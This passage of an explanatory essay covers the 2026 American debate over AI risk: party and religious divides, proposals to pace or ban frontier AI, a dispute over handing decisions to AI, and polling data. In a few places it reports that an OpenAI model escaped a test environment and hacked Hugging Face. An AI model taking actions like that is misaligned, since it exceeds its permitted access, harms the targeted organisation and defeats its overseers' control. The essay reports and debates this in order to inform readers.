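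People's Policy Project finds this objection baffling and replies that Trump has bullied private companies without owning them, and that he shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen". The government has long owned the Postal Service, Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, yet Trump has done little with them. His most significant use of the newer stakes in 29 companies was to keep a steel plant in Illinois open. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because a president with influence over half the board of a chatbot company could try to monitor people or change what millions of them read, which he couldn't do with a steel plant.

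The bill's limit of four commissioners from one party may not help much. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar limit, and Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025.

The same worry applies to ordinary regulation. The Annenberg and Pew polls found that most Democrats want more regulation of AI, and that most have little confidence in the present government to provide it. An agency that can block any model it judges unsafe can protect the public, but it can also punish a company whose chatbot criticises the president or whose managers refuse to help with surveillance. Someone can want an agency to protect the public in this way and still expect the officials in charge to prefer using its power to punish companies.

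One way to limit abuse of power is to write rules that leave officials less choice. Congress can ban a practice outright, let injured people sue, or leave enforcement to the states. But fixed rules become outdated quickly when the technology changes, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. People's Policy Project admires the speed and flexibility of public ownership, which also make it dangerous under a president who abuses it.

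### Democrats and the industry

Bernie Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the party hasn't adopted his approach. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (January 2026) described a split in the party between those who wanted to campaign against technology billionaires and those who wanted to seem friendly to innovation.

The first group sees AI as a chance to win back workers from a president who has allied himself with the industry. Attacking data centres had already helped Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia win their 2025 races for governor. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, explained, "Voters don't like subsidizing rich people."

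Pro-growth Democrats argue that AI could raise living standards, and that a country that leads in AI will have more influence over its rules. Senator Mark Warner promised voters that innovation could give everyone "a fair shot at the American dream" while acknowledging their fears about jobs. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, wants a federal standard and asks technology companies whether they would prefer rules from 17 states or from Congress. Eleven advocacy groups complained that the commission's leaders were too close to the industry. Another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, owned more than $40 million in Microsoft stock, according to The Nation (2025).

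Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, told The Bulwark in *Dems to America* that Democrats should defend real life against "digital dopamine", by which he means endless scrolling, pornography and online gambling. A traditionalist could make much the same argument.

Democratic leaders have been slow to take a position on AI. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor 2026), five Democratic pollsters and strategists blamed this on the industry's money, timid leadership, campaigns that look only to the next election, and a habit of trusting markets. Alex Jacquez, who advised Sanders's 2020 campaign, called the question of which party voters trust on AI "a true jump ball". Several of the strategists described the 2028 presidential race as the "AI election", and Winsor warns that Hawley or another Republican could outflank the Democrats on the issue.

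The agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it seems, because several have worked for progressive candidates or groups. One of them, Alyssa Cass, advised Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI regulation central to his campaign for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary by 39 to 35 per cent. By Gage's count, groups that favour AI safety rules had spent $21.3 million to support him, and an industry group had spent $8.2 million against him. One crowded primary in Manhattan can't show what would happen if the whole party opposed the industry.

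Politicians who are reluctant to choose may still act. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York rewrote a state AI safety bill with wording that technology companies preferred, according to a report that The Nation cites. The next summer she paused new data centres.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

A dispute about extinction broke out within the left in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety group partly funded by Elon Musk's foundation, published a letter calling for a six-month halt to development of the most powerful AI. The letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague, who objected. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

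Critics from the AI ethics camp argue that attention is limited, so when senators spend time on machines that might kill everyone in 2040, they have less time for present harms, such as arrests based on faulty face matches. They also argue that the warnings help AI companies by making their products seem extraordinarily powerful to investors, and that talk of what AI may decide to do shifts blame from its makers to the machine. Two months after the letter, Altman and other company leaders signed the statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Fortune, 2023), which made it easier to believe that the warnings served the companies.

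*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from real harms. In one version, the talk brings in hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did increase investment, that need not distract people from problems such as biased software.

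In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), those who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence that readers can worry about both at once. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures and research funders, which have limited time and money and were the critics' main worry.

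Members of the safety camp can reply that present harms and possible future ones often call for the same rules. An auditor with access to a model can test it for both racial bias and a tendency to deceive users. VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden, took a similar position in 2023 when she endorsed a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserve urgent attention. Some rules would address only one kind of harm, however. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would not help a tenant rejected by screening software.

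The suspicion of flattery returned in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of extinction above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as a blunder or as "fear marketing" before the company sold shares to the public. But Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, gives odds of 10 to 20 per cent. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, said the companies keep developing AI because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. That explanation should be familiar to people on the left, because it attributes the danger to competition for profit.

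Bernie Sanders has moved furthest. In the summer of 2025 he said that humans might lose control of AI. In February 2026 he told an audience at Stanford University that the country needed to "slow this thing down" (Gambino, *‘Slow this thing down’*), and in April he brought Chinese and American scientists together to discuss the threat. He then called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. On 3 September he announced a bill for a permanent ban, which made him the first prominent American politician to propose one, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He blames the same few owners for this danger and for job losses and harm to privacy and children's mental health, so people who accept his view can worry about both present harms and extinction.

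Left-wing writers have been slower to change. Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, argued that magazines such as The Nation and n+1 had settled on the view that chatbots merely predict the next word, or are "spicy autocomplete", as the novelist Cory Doctorow put it. Kagan-Kans compared this to dismissing carbon dioxide because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. The description of chatbots may be accurate, but it doesn't show that their effects are small. In autumn 2025 n+1 predicted that AI's progress would stall, and within weeks companies released three much stronger models.

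Kagan-Kans also found it odd that the same writers expect bosses to replace workers with machines that can't do the work. This is less contradictory than he thinks, because a manager who believes a sales pitch can fire people anyway. The journalist Brian Merchant defended the left in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, citing polls that show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI. But Bracy, a progressive, concedes in *The Critics are Right* that the right has the more moving message. Conservatives talk about children, love and the dignity of work, while the left is either dismissive or responds with "governance frameworks and economic theories".

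At least one conservative has moved towards the liberal position. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026), a senior editor at The American Conservative, admits with some pain that he agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist he usually attacks. Klein had said that people increasingly depend on a digital world in which AIs need to act reliably, and that AIs currently "are not acting reliably". Day thinks the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents proved this, and he agrees with Klein that AI needs regulation. The hack also shows that calling AI "autocomplete" is a poor reason not to worry about it, since a program can break into a company's computers whether or not it understands what it is doing.

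Day acknowledges that he doesn't speak for the right. He sees a conservative consensus forming against "AI doomerism", and his own magazine's executive director disagrees with him. He also expects Democrats to preach about AI without solving the problems it causes. A free-market supporter writing in The Blaze had a similar reaction to one of Sanders's articles. He shared the senator's fears and thought the article sounded like something he could have written himself, but he didn't support Sanders's policies.

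## How do the divisions among technologists compare?

People who build, fund or study AI disagree mostly about how fast it should develop and who should set the pace. Neither party nor religion predicts their positions well, since both sides include Trump donors and Christians. The best-known technologists share the hope that AI will free people from disease and other old limits, and this separates them from traditionalists more than their disagreement about speed does.

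### The case for speed

The best-known statement of accelerationism is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that societies must grow or stagnate, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in many countries and resources are limited, so most growth has to come from technology. In his view, markets develop technology better than planners because no planner knows enough, and AI matters most because extra intelligence helps people solve every other problem. Andreessen concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

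This reasoning omits the people who might die if AI is developed too quickly. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths because cures came later. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000 (1 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would accept the delay if a year of extra work could reduce the danger at all. Andreessen would not, because he thinks the danger is close to zero. A few months before the manifesto, he wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

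Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for a campaign against technology. He therefore treats the AI safety and AI ethics camps as a single opponent, although the two rarely write papers together.

By 2026 some opponents of a slowdown were warning that it could concentrate power. In July, when employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied the same day that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). If governments let only a few approved companies build the most powerful AI, those companies may gain more power than anyone can check. This argument could persuade people on the left. But Meta would probably be one of the approved companies, and its chief scientist signed the employees' request.

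### The case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

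He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". It works best for the company in the lead, but he admits that leading speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that stays ahead for the sake of safety from one that wants to win. The method also seems to work better for practices that cost little money. A rival may copy a popular safety test to attract staff, but it has much less reason to copy a delay that loses it customers.

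Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: AI's benefits are great, he believes companies can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. Trump also uses China to argue against a slowdown. Amodei instead wants to restrict chip exports to China to protect America's lead, and to seek a safety agreement with China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has opposed him on China all year, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

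Others who fear losing control of AI want to go further. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want a halt, and some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### The case for changing institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that accelerationists and their critics both pay too much attention to the technology. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change.

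Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. Many enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptics about this bottleneck, but they also ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

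The three researchers sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take such bottlenecks seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. Other people protect existing professions and rules as if these should never change. The researchers want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and have founded a non-profit, STABL, to study how institutions can adapt and how society can become more resilient to harm.

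Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and rejected treating AI like a separate species.

Amodei agrees with Kapoor and his co-authors that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Kapoor and his co-authors think this slowness delays AI's effects, including harmful ones, but Amodei fears that institutions will react too late.

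Who is right probably depends on the harm. A hospital has to buy an AI system, test it and train its staff before the system can replace anybody, so the bottlenecks there are real. But OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face without the company having to adopt anything first. For that kind of danger, the three researchers propose resilience, which includes defences that work even when a model misbehaves.

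Bottlenecks may also be weakest inside the AI companies, where the people who build a new model are the first to use it. If AI could do AI research on its own, capabilities might improve very quickly whatever happened in hospitals. Kapoor and his co-authors take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. Later in November, Anthropic announced a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" of mathematics, which is consistent with that gap because a computer can check a proof. The rejections are weaker evidence about future models, since models improve within months, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

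### Experts and the public

Surveys are a better source on ordinary researchers, who get less attention than executives and essayists. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 1,013 American AI experts with 5,410 adults from Pew's random panel, all surveyed between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 conferences on subjects from engineering to ethics.

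| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
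| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, but just as worried about false information and bias. Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Optimism about AI therefore doesn't imply support for the light rules the tech right wants.

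People who expect AI to do good are more likely to choose a career in it, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people optimistic about AI. McClain and colleagues also had no reliable figures for all American AI experts, so they couldn't correct their sample, and the results describe only those who answered.

Among experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was smaller among the public, at 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women. Female experts were still more hopeful than men in the general public, so the larger share of men among experts can't explain why experts are more positive than the public.

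An expert's employer also seems to matter. Of the experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The general public, at 59 per cent, was closer to the academics. Company employees may know more about their employers' safeguards, or they may find it uncomfortable to distrust the people who pay them.

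*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also compared researchers with the public, using a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. Both groups answered the same questions about AI with subjective experience, which the study defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain.

Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such AI would exist by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, while the public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. They differed much more about what to do. Among the public, 66 per cent wanted governments to regulate such AI now, compared with 41 per cent of researchers, and 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. Different timelines can't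 explain these gaps of about 25 points, because the two groups' timelines hardly differed.

Religious members of the public were more cautious about AI that can feel, but religious researchers were more likely to support encouraging it. This suggests that faith by itself does not make people oppose such AI. Perhaps religious people who object to it rarely become AI researchers. Religious people who do join the field may see their work as part of God's creation, as the Vatican sees technology in general.

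The study can't test these explanations, and it provides little evidence about religious researchers. Each person rated seven of 14 statements about policy and risk, chosen at random, so only about 290 researchers rated each statement, and only some of them were religious. The responses also date from May 2024, before the conflicts of 2026 made regulation more pressing for the people who build AI.

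### The fight over pace in 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. About a week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI which automates AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" such research. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later reached 1,171. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

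The employees asked for a way to slow or stop AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to use it yet. Their letter is therefore milder than the 2023 call for a six-month halt, but Huxiu points out that the earlier campaign came from outsiders and lacked the support of key people at the leading companies. The number of signatures doesn't show how common the worry is among AI workers, since there was no opposing letter for those who disagreed to sign.

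Critics find it odd that companies ask to be slowed down while they keep building faster. It makes more sense if each company would rather slow down with its rivals than race them, but would lose most by slowing down alone. Such a company would keep building and ask the government to restrain it along with its rivals. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the problem in a comment on the letter: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

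Amodei published a three-step plan on 12 September, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh. The shorter wait suggests that a company will risk less restraint on its own than it would accept as law.

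The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Their worry resembles the traditionalists' fear of AI that works exactly as intended, but it concerns control rather than families.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies with small custom models can't. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

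Sacks's objection to audits and risk assessments is a good one if the law covers small companies. Amodei describes his proposals as rules for frontier AI, so a law could exempt anyone far from the frontier. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and alter, so Congress would have to decide how much danger to tolerate for the sake of competition. The objection is much weaker against the speed limit, because a compulsory wait between models hurts the leading company most by giving everyone behind it time to catch up.

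Some people who distrust the industry also distrust Amodei. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In the conservative National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. These critics may be right about his motives, but that wouldn't make his proposed rules bad. A law written by Congress and enforced by independent inspectors would meet much of Karpf's objection, even if Amodei had suggested it.

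### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Another argument broke out in late November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can drive, cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to insist on doing these things themselves.

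Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to keep their power over the future. Dean Ball, who was the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". He told Mills that it was very common among AI safety researchers, though not all of them welcomed it.

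Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by Mills's report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accepts the second and wants democratic processes to control AI. He also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

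Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and a parliament, but many decisions fall in between. Software that decides which patients get scarce organs is completing a task, but it is also applying a rule about who lives, which a hospital board or legislature would normally make. In February Amodei said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The Vatican holds that a human being must always make the decision about a patient's treatment, which would rule out handing it to AI even if AI made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors.

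His rivals' slogans don't settle such cases either, because their companies also sell AI that works unsupervised. People could also lose control while keeping formal authority, for example if ministers signed whatever the software recommended. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years no one will understand finance, politics or science any more.

Some executives privately worry that talk of a handover feeds the public backlash against AI. Such talk has already prompted a religious argument from at least one Democrat. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

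### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel uses the Bible to reach nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation. His four lectures on the Antichrist in 2025 were for the ACTS 17 Collective, a non-profit that promotes Christianity among technologists. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them "surprisingly libertarian". The argument runs roughly as follows:

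1. AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics threaten people everywhere, so frightened people look to a world government for protection.
2. A leader who talks about these dangers constantly can use the fear to gain power.
3. Nobody could escape from a government that ruled the whole world.
4. The Bible warns of a deceiver who will seek such power, and Christians have a duty to watch for the signs.
5. Christians should therefore be suspicious of people who want to restrain technology because of its dangers.

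In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel agreed that most people now neglect the duty to watch, and he mentioned Nero and Napoleon as possible forerunners of the Antichrist. He said in the lectures that the modern version is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025).

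Thiel says he could make a secular argument that a world state would turn the planet into a prison and probably tax people heavily. But he thinks that without the Bible people "will never find it scary enough" to resist. By his own account, then, much of the theology's purpose is to motivate people who might ignore a political argument. This means he relies on fear of catastrophe himself, although he warns against leaders who use fear of a different catastrophe to win obedience.

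The last step is the weakest because most proposals to regulate AI don't involve a world government, though such a government would certainly regulate AI. Amodei proposes an American law, and a state ban on AI companions for children would do little to bring about global rule. The fear of world government is a more reasonable objection to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

In 2026 Thiel published the argument in First Things, drawing on the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and Pope Benedict XVI. Fortune (2026) accepts that he is serious about theology but notes that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. His business interests are a reason to examine the argument closely, though they don't refute it. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with him, says the argument deserves attention from believers and unbelievers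 alike. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel accused both men of exploiting AI's unpopularity at closed talks in Nashville in October. Thiel, a Christian, was thus accusing the head of the largest Christian church of something close to helping the Antichrist's cause.

### Party, religion and human limits

Large political donors give a rough test of whether technologists' views on AI divide by party, and donors to the same party disagree. Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, called for a halt to AI training in 2023 and backed the direction of Amodei's plan in September 2026. Andreessen also supported Trump but opposes restraint. Among Democratic donors, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has paid for much of the research on AI safety, while Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, argues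 for releasing AI widely and fixing problems along the way.

Four billionaires can't represent a profession, but they show that party support doesn't determine views of AI risk. Sometimes views on AI policy influence party support instead. Andreessen supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 but endorsed Trump in 2024, citing the Biden administration's policies on AI and cryptocurrency among his reasons. An older survey of technology entrepreneurs, by the political scientists David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, found that they agreed with Democrats on taxing the rich and on social issues but were closer to Republicans on regulating business. The survey appeared in 2019, before ChatGPT and before much of Silicon Valley dropped its opposition to Trump.

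Religion is also a poor guide to someone's views on AI risk. Thiel, a Christian, fears the people who want to restrain AI, while the evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez fear AI that nobody can control.

The division is different over human limits, such as ageing, death and the need to learn from other people. In his manifesto, Andreessen claims to hold Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", but he uses it only against economic planners, while John Ehrett uses it against Silicon Valley. Amodei disagrees with Andreessen about pace, but suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might double the human lifespan. Musk, who expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, supports technology to connect brains to computers. The conservatives who signed "A Future for the Family" oppose radical life extension, so they would object to what Amodei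 and Musk hope for even if both men succeeded in making AI safe. Boyle's alliance had to overcome the same disagreement.

The table gives typical positions, and every group has dissenters.

| Group | Main harm feared | Pace wanted | Who should decide | Keep human limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Delay, stagnation and defeat by China | As fast as possible | Markets and developers | No, overcome them |
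| AI safety camp | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | Slower; some want a halt | Governments, with outside inspectors | Often no, but humans should keep control |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Institutions that fail to adapt | As fast as reformed institutions can manage | Existing and new institutions | Not central to their argument |
| Populists and traditionalists | Lost jobs, weaker families and control by an elite | Slower, especially for automation and children's products | Parents, communities and elected officials | Yes, though curing disease is welcome |
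| Pro-business Republicans | Overregulation and defeat by China | Fast | Companies, under light national rules | No common view |
| Vatican and Southern Baptists | Damage to human dignity | No fixed pace; moral limits come first | Accountable people at every level | Yes, as part of being a creature of God |
| Liberals and the left | Concentrated power, lost jobs and discrimination | From regulated growth to a ban on superintelligence | Regulators, courts, workers or public owners | Rarely the main concern |

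## Can framing make AI risk a partisan issue, or stop it becoming one?

Framing can make AI risk a partisan issue or help keep it from becoming one, at least while the issue is new. Some state AI bills won votes from both parties when their supporters talked about transparency, while arguments about racial bias divided legislators. Signals from party leaders may matter more than framing, as they did with climate change, but few experiments have tested this for AI.

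### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that few voters have time to study AI, so they adopt the position of a politician they trust. *Who Gets to Come In?* summarises research which found that people often side with a favoured politician against the experts, and that signals from politicians did much to create distrust of scientists during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the same holds for AI, Republicans may give little weight to researchers' warnings when Trump dismisses them.

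Another explanation is that people respond to values they already hold. Someone who believes that governments regulate badly will doubt AI rules without being prompted by a politician. A 2025 study of Americans and Germans, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, predicted on similar grounds that Republicans would accept controls on AI output for safety, which fits conservative ideas about protection, but resist controls meant to reduce bias.

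People's answers to questions about AI regulation may also partly reflect what they think of whoever is president. The three explanations make different predictions.

| What changes | If people follow leaders | If values drive opinion | If people judge whoever is in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, still president, calls for a slowdown | Republican support for a slowdown rises | Little change | Little change |
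| A Democratic president keeps Trump's AI policy | Depends on what party leaders then say | Little change | Democrats gain confidence and Republicans lose it |
| The debate moves from child safety to racial bias | Little change until leaders speak | The gap widens | Little change |

The 29-point swing in confidence in the government after Trump replaced Biden is strong evidence that people judge whoever is in power. But beliefs about government probably matter too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023, when Biden was president, and found that Republican officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones, with a wider gap on bias audits for hiring software than on retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. Distrust of Biden could explain some of this, but Democrats still wanted more regulation than Republicans in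 2026, under a president most of them distrusted.

Evidence is mixed on whether people follow political leaders on AI. In September 2026, shortly after Trump rejected a slowdown, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say AI development was too fast. But after Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products (The Washington Times, 2026), Republicans still rated the company about as highly as Democrats did. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* also describes voters who disagree with the administration they elected.

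AP-NORC finished its September interviews the day before Trump signed the safety accord with six AI companies. If it repeated its question about speed, the change among Republicans would be a test of his influence, but only a rough one, because he endorsed both safeguards and rapid construction of data centres on the same day.

### The same public, different questions

In December 2025 Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters whether the top priority for US policy on AI development should be "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Eighty per cent chose careful development and 19 per cent chose rapid advancement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports majorities for careful development in every group, with Democrats more likely than Republicans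 to choose it.

Politico's poll of 13–15 September 2026 made the downside of caution more prominent. Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63 per cent: 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

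The table compares three questions that asked people to choose between caution and progress.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | All | By party or vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of China | 80–19 | Majorities of both parties chose care |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80–19 | Democrats 83% and Republicans 77% for protection |
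| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is good enough | Continue, because of the benefits | 48–31 | Harris voters 58–28, Trump voters 44–40 |

People can choose "careful development" without giving anything up, since a country can be careful and still lead, but a pause means giving up something definite. The polls' methods also differed, with Fox interviewing registered voters, many of them by telephone, and Politico's pollster questioning 2,064 adults online. The passage of time probably doesn't explain the lower support for caution in September, because Americans had become more worried about AI since December.

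Questions with identical overall results may still measure different attitudes. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose care over speed. But *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May only 66 per cent of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88 per cent of those over 65. Young people may take "innovation" to mean new products and "rapid advancement" to mean a race.

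Politico's figures also help to separate fear of AI from willingness to act on it. Among Harris voters, 70 per cent were worried about at least a moderate risk to humanity and 58 per cent wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, the figures were 60 and 44 per cent, which leaves a 14-point gap on a pause. If everyone who wanted a pause was also worried, 83 per cent of worried Harris voters wanted one, compared with 73 per cent of worried Trump voters. Had worried Trump voters been as willing to act as worried Harris voters, about 50 per cent of all Trump voters would have backed a pause. By this calculation, about 8 points of the gap come from fear and 6 from willingness to act. This is only an estimate, because some people want a pause to save jobs and may not be worried about a risk to humanity.

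Competition with China is an obvious reason why some Trump voters who fear AI would still want America to keep building it. Landymore (2026) concludes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Americans largely agree about the threat but disagree about what to do. Politico found that Trump voters were especially keen to keep America's lead. But one poll can't show that fears of China are "driving" polarisation, as Goddard's headline has it. Trump voters might want to stay ahead of China because Trump says so, or because they cared about national strength long before he mentioned AI.

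### An experiment on rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Participants in a conjoint experiment choose between pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from those choices how much each feature mattered.

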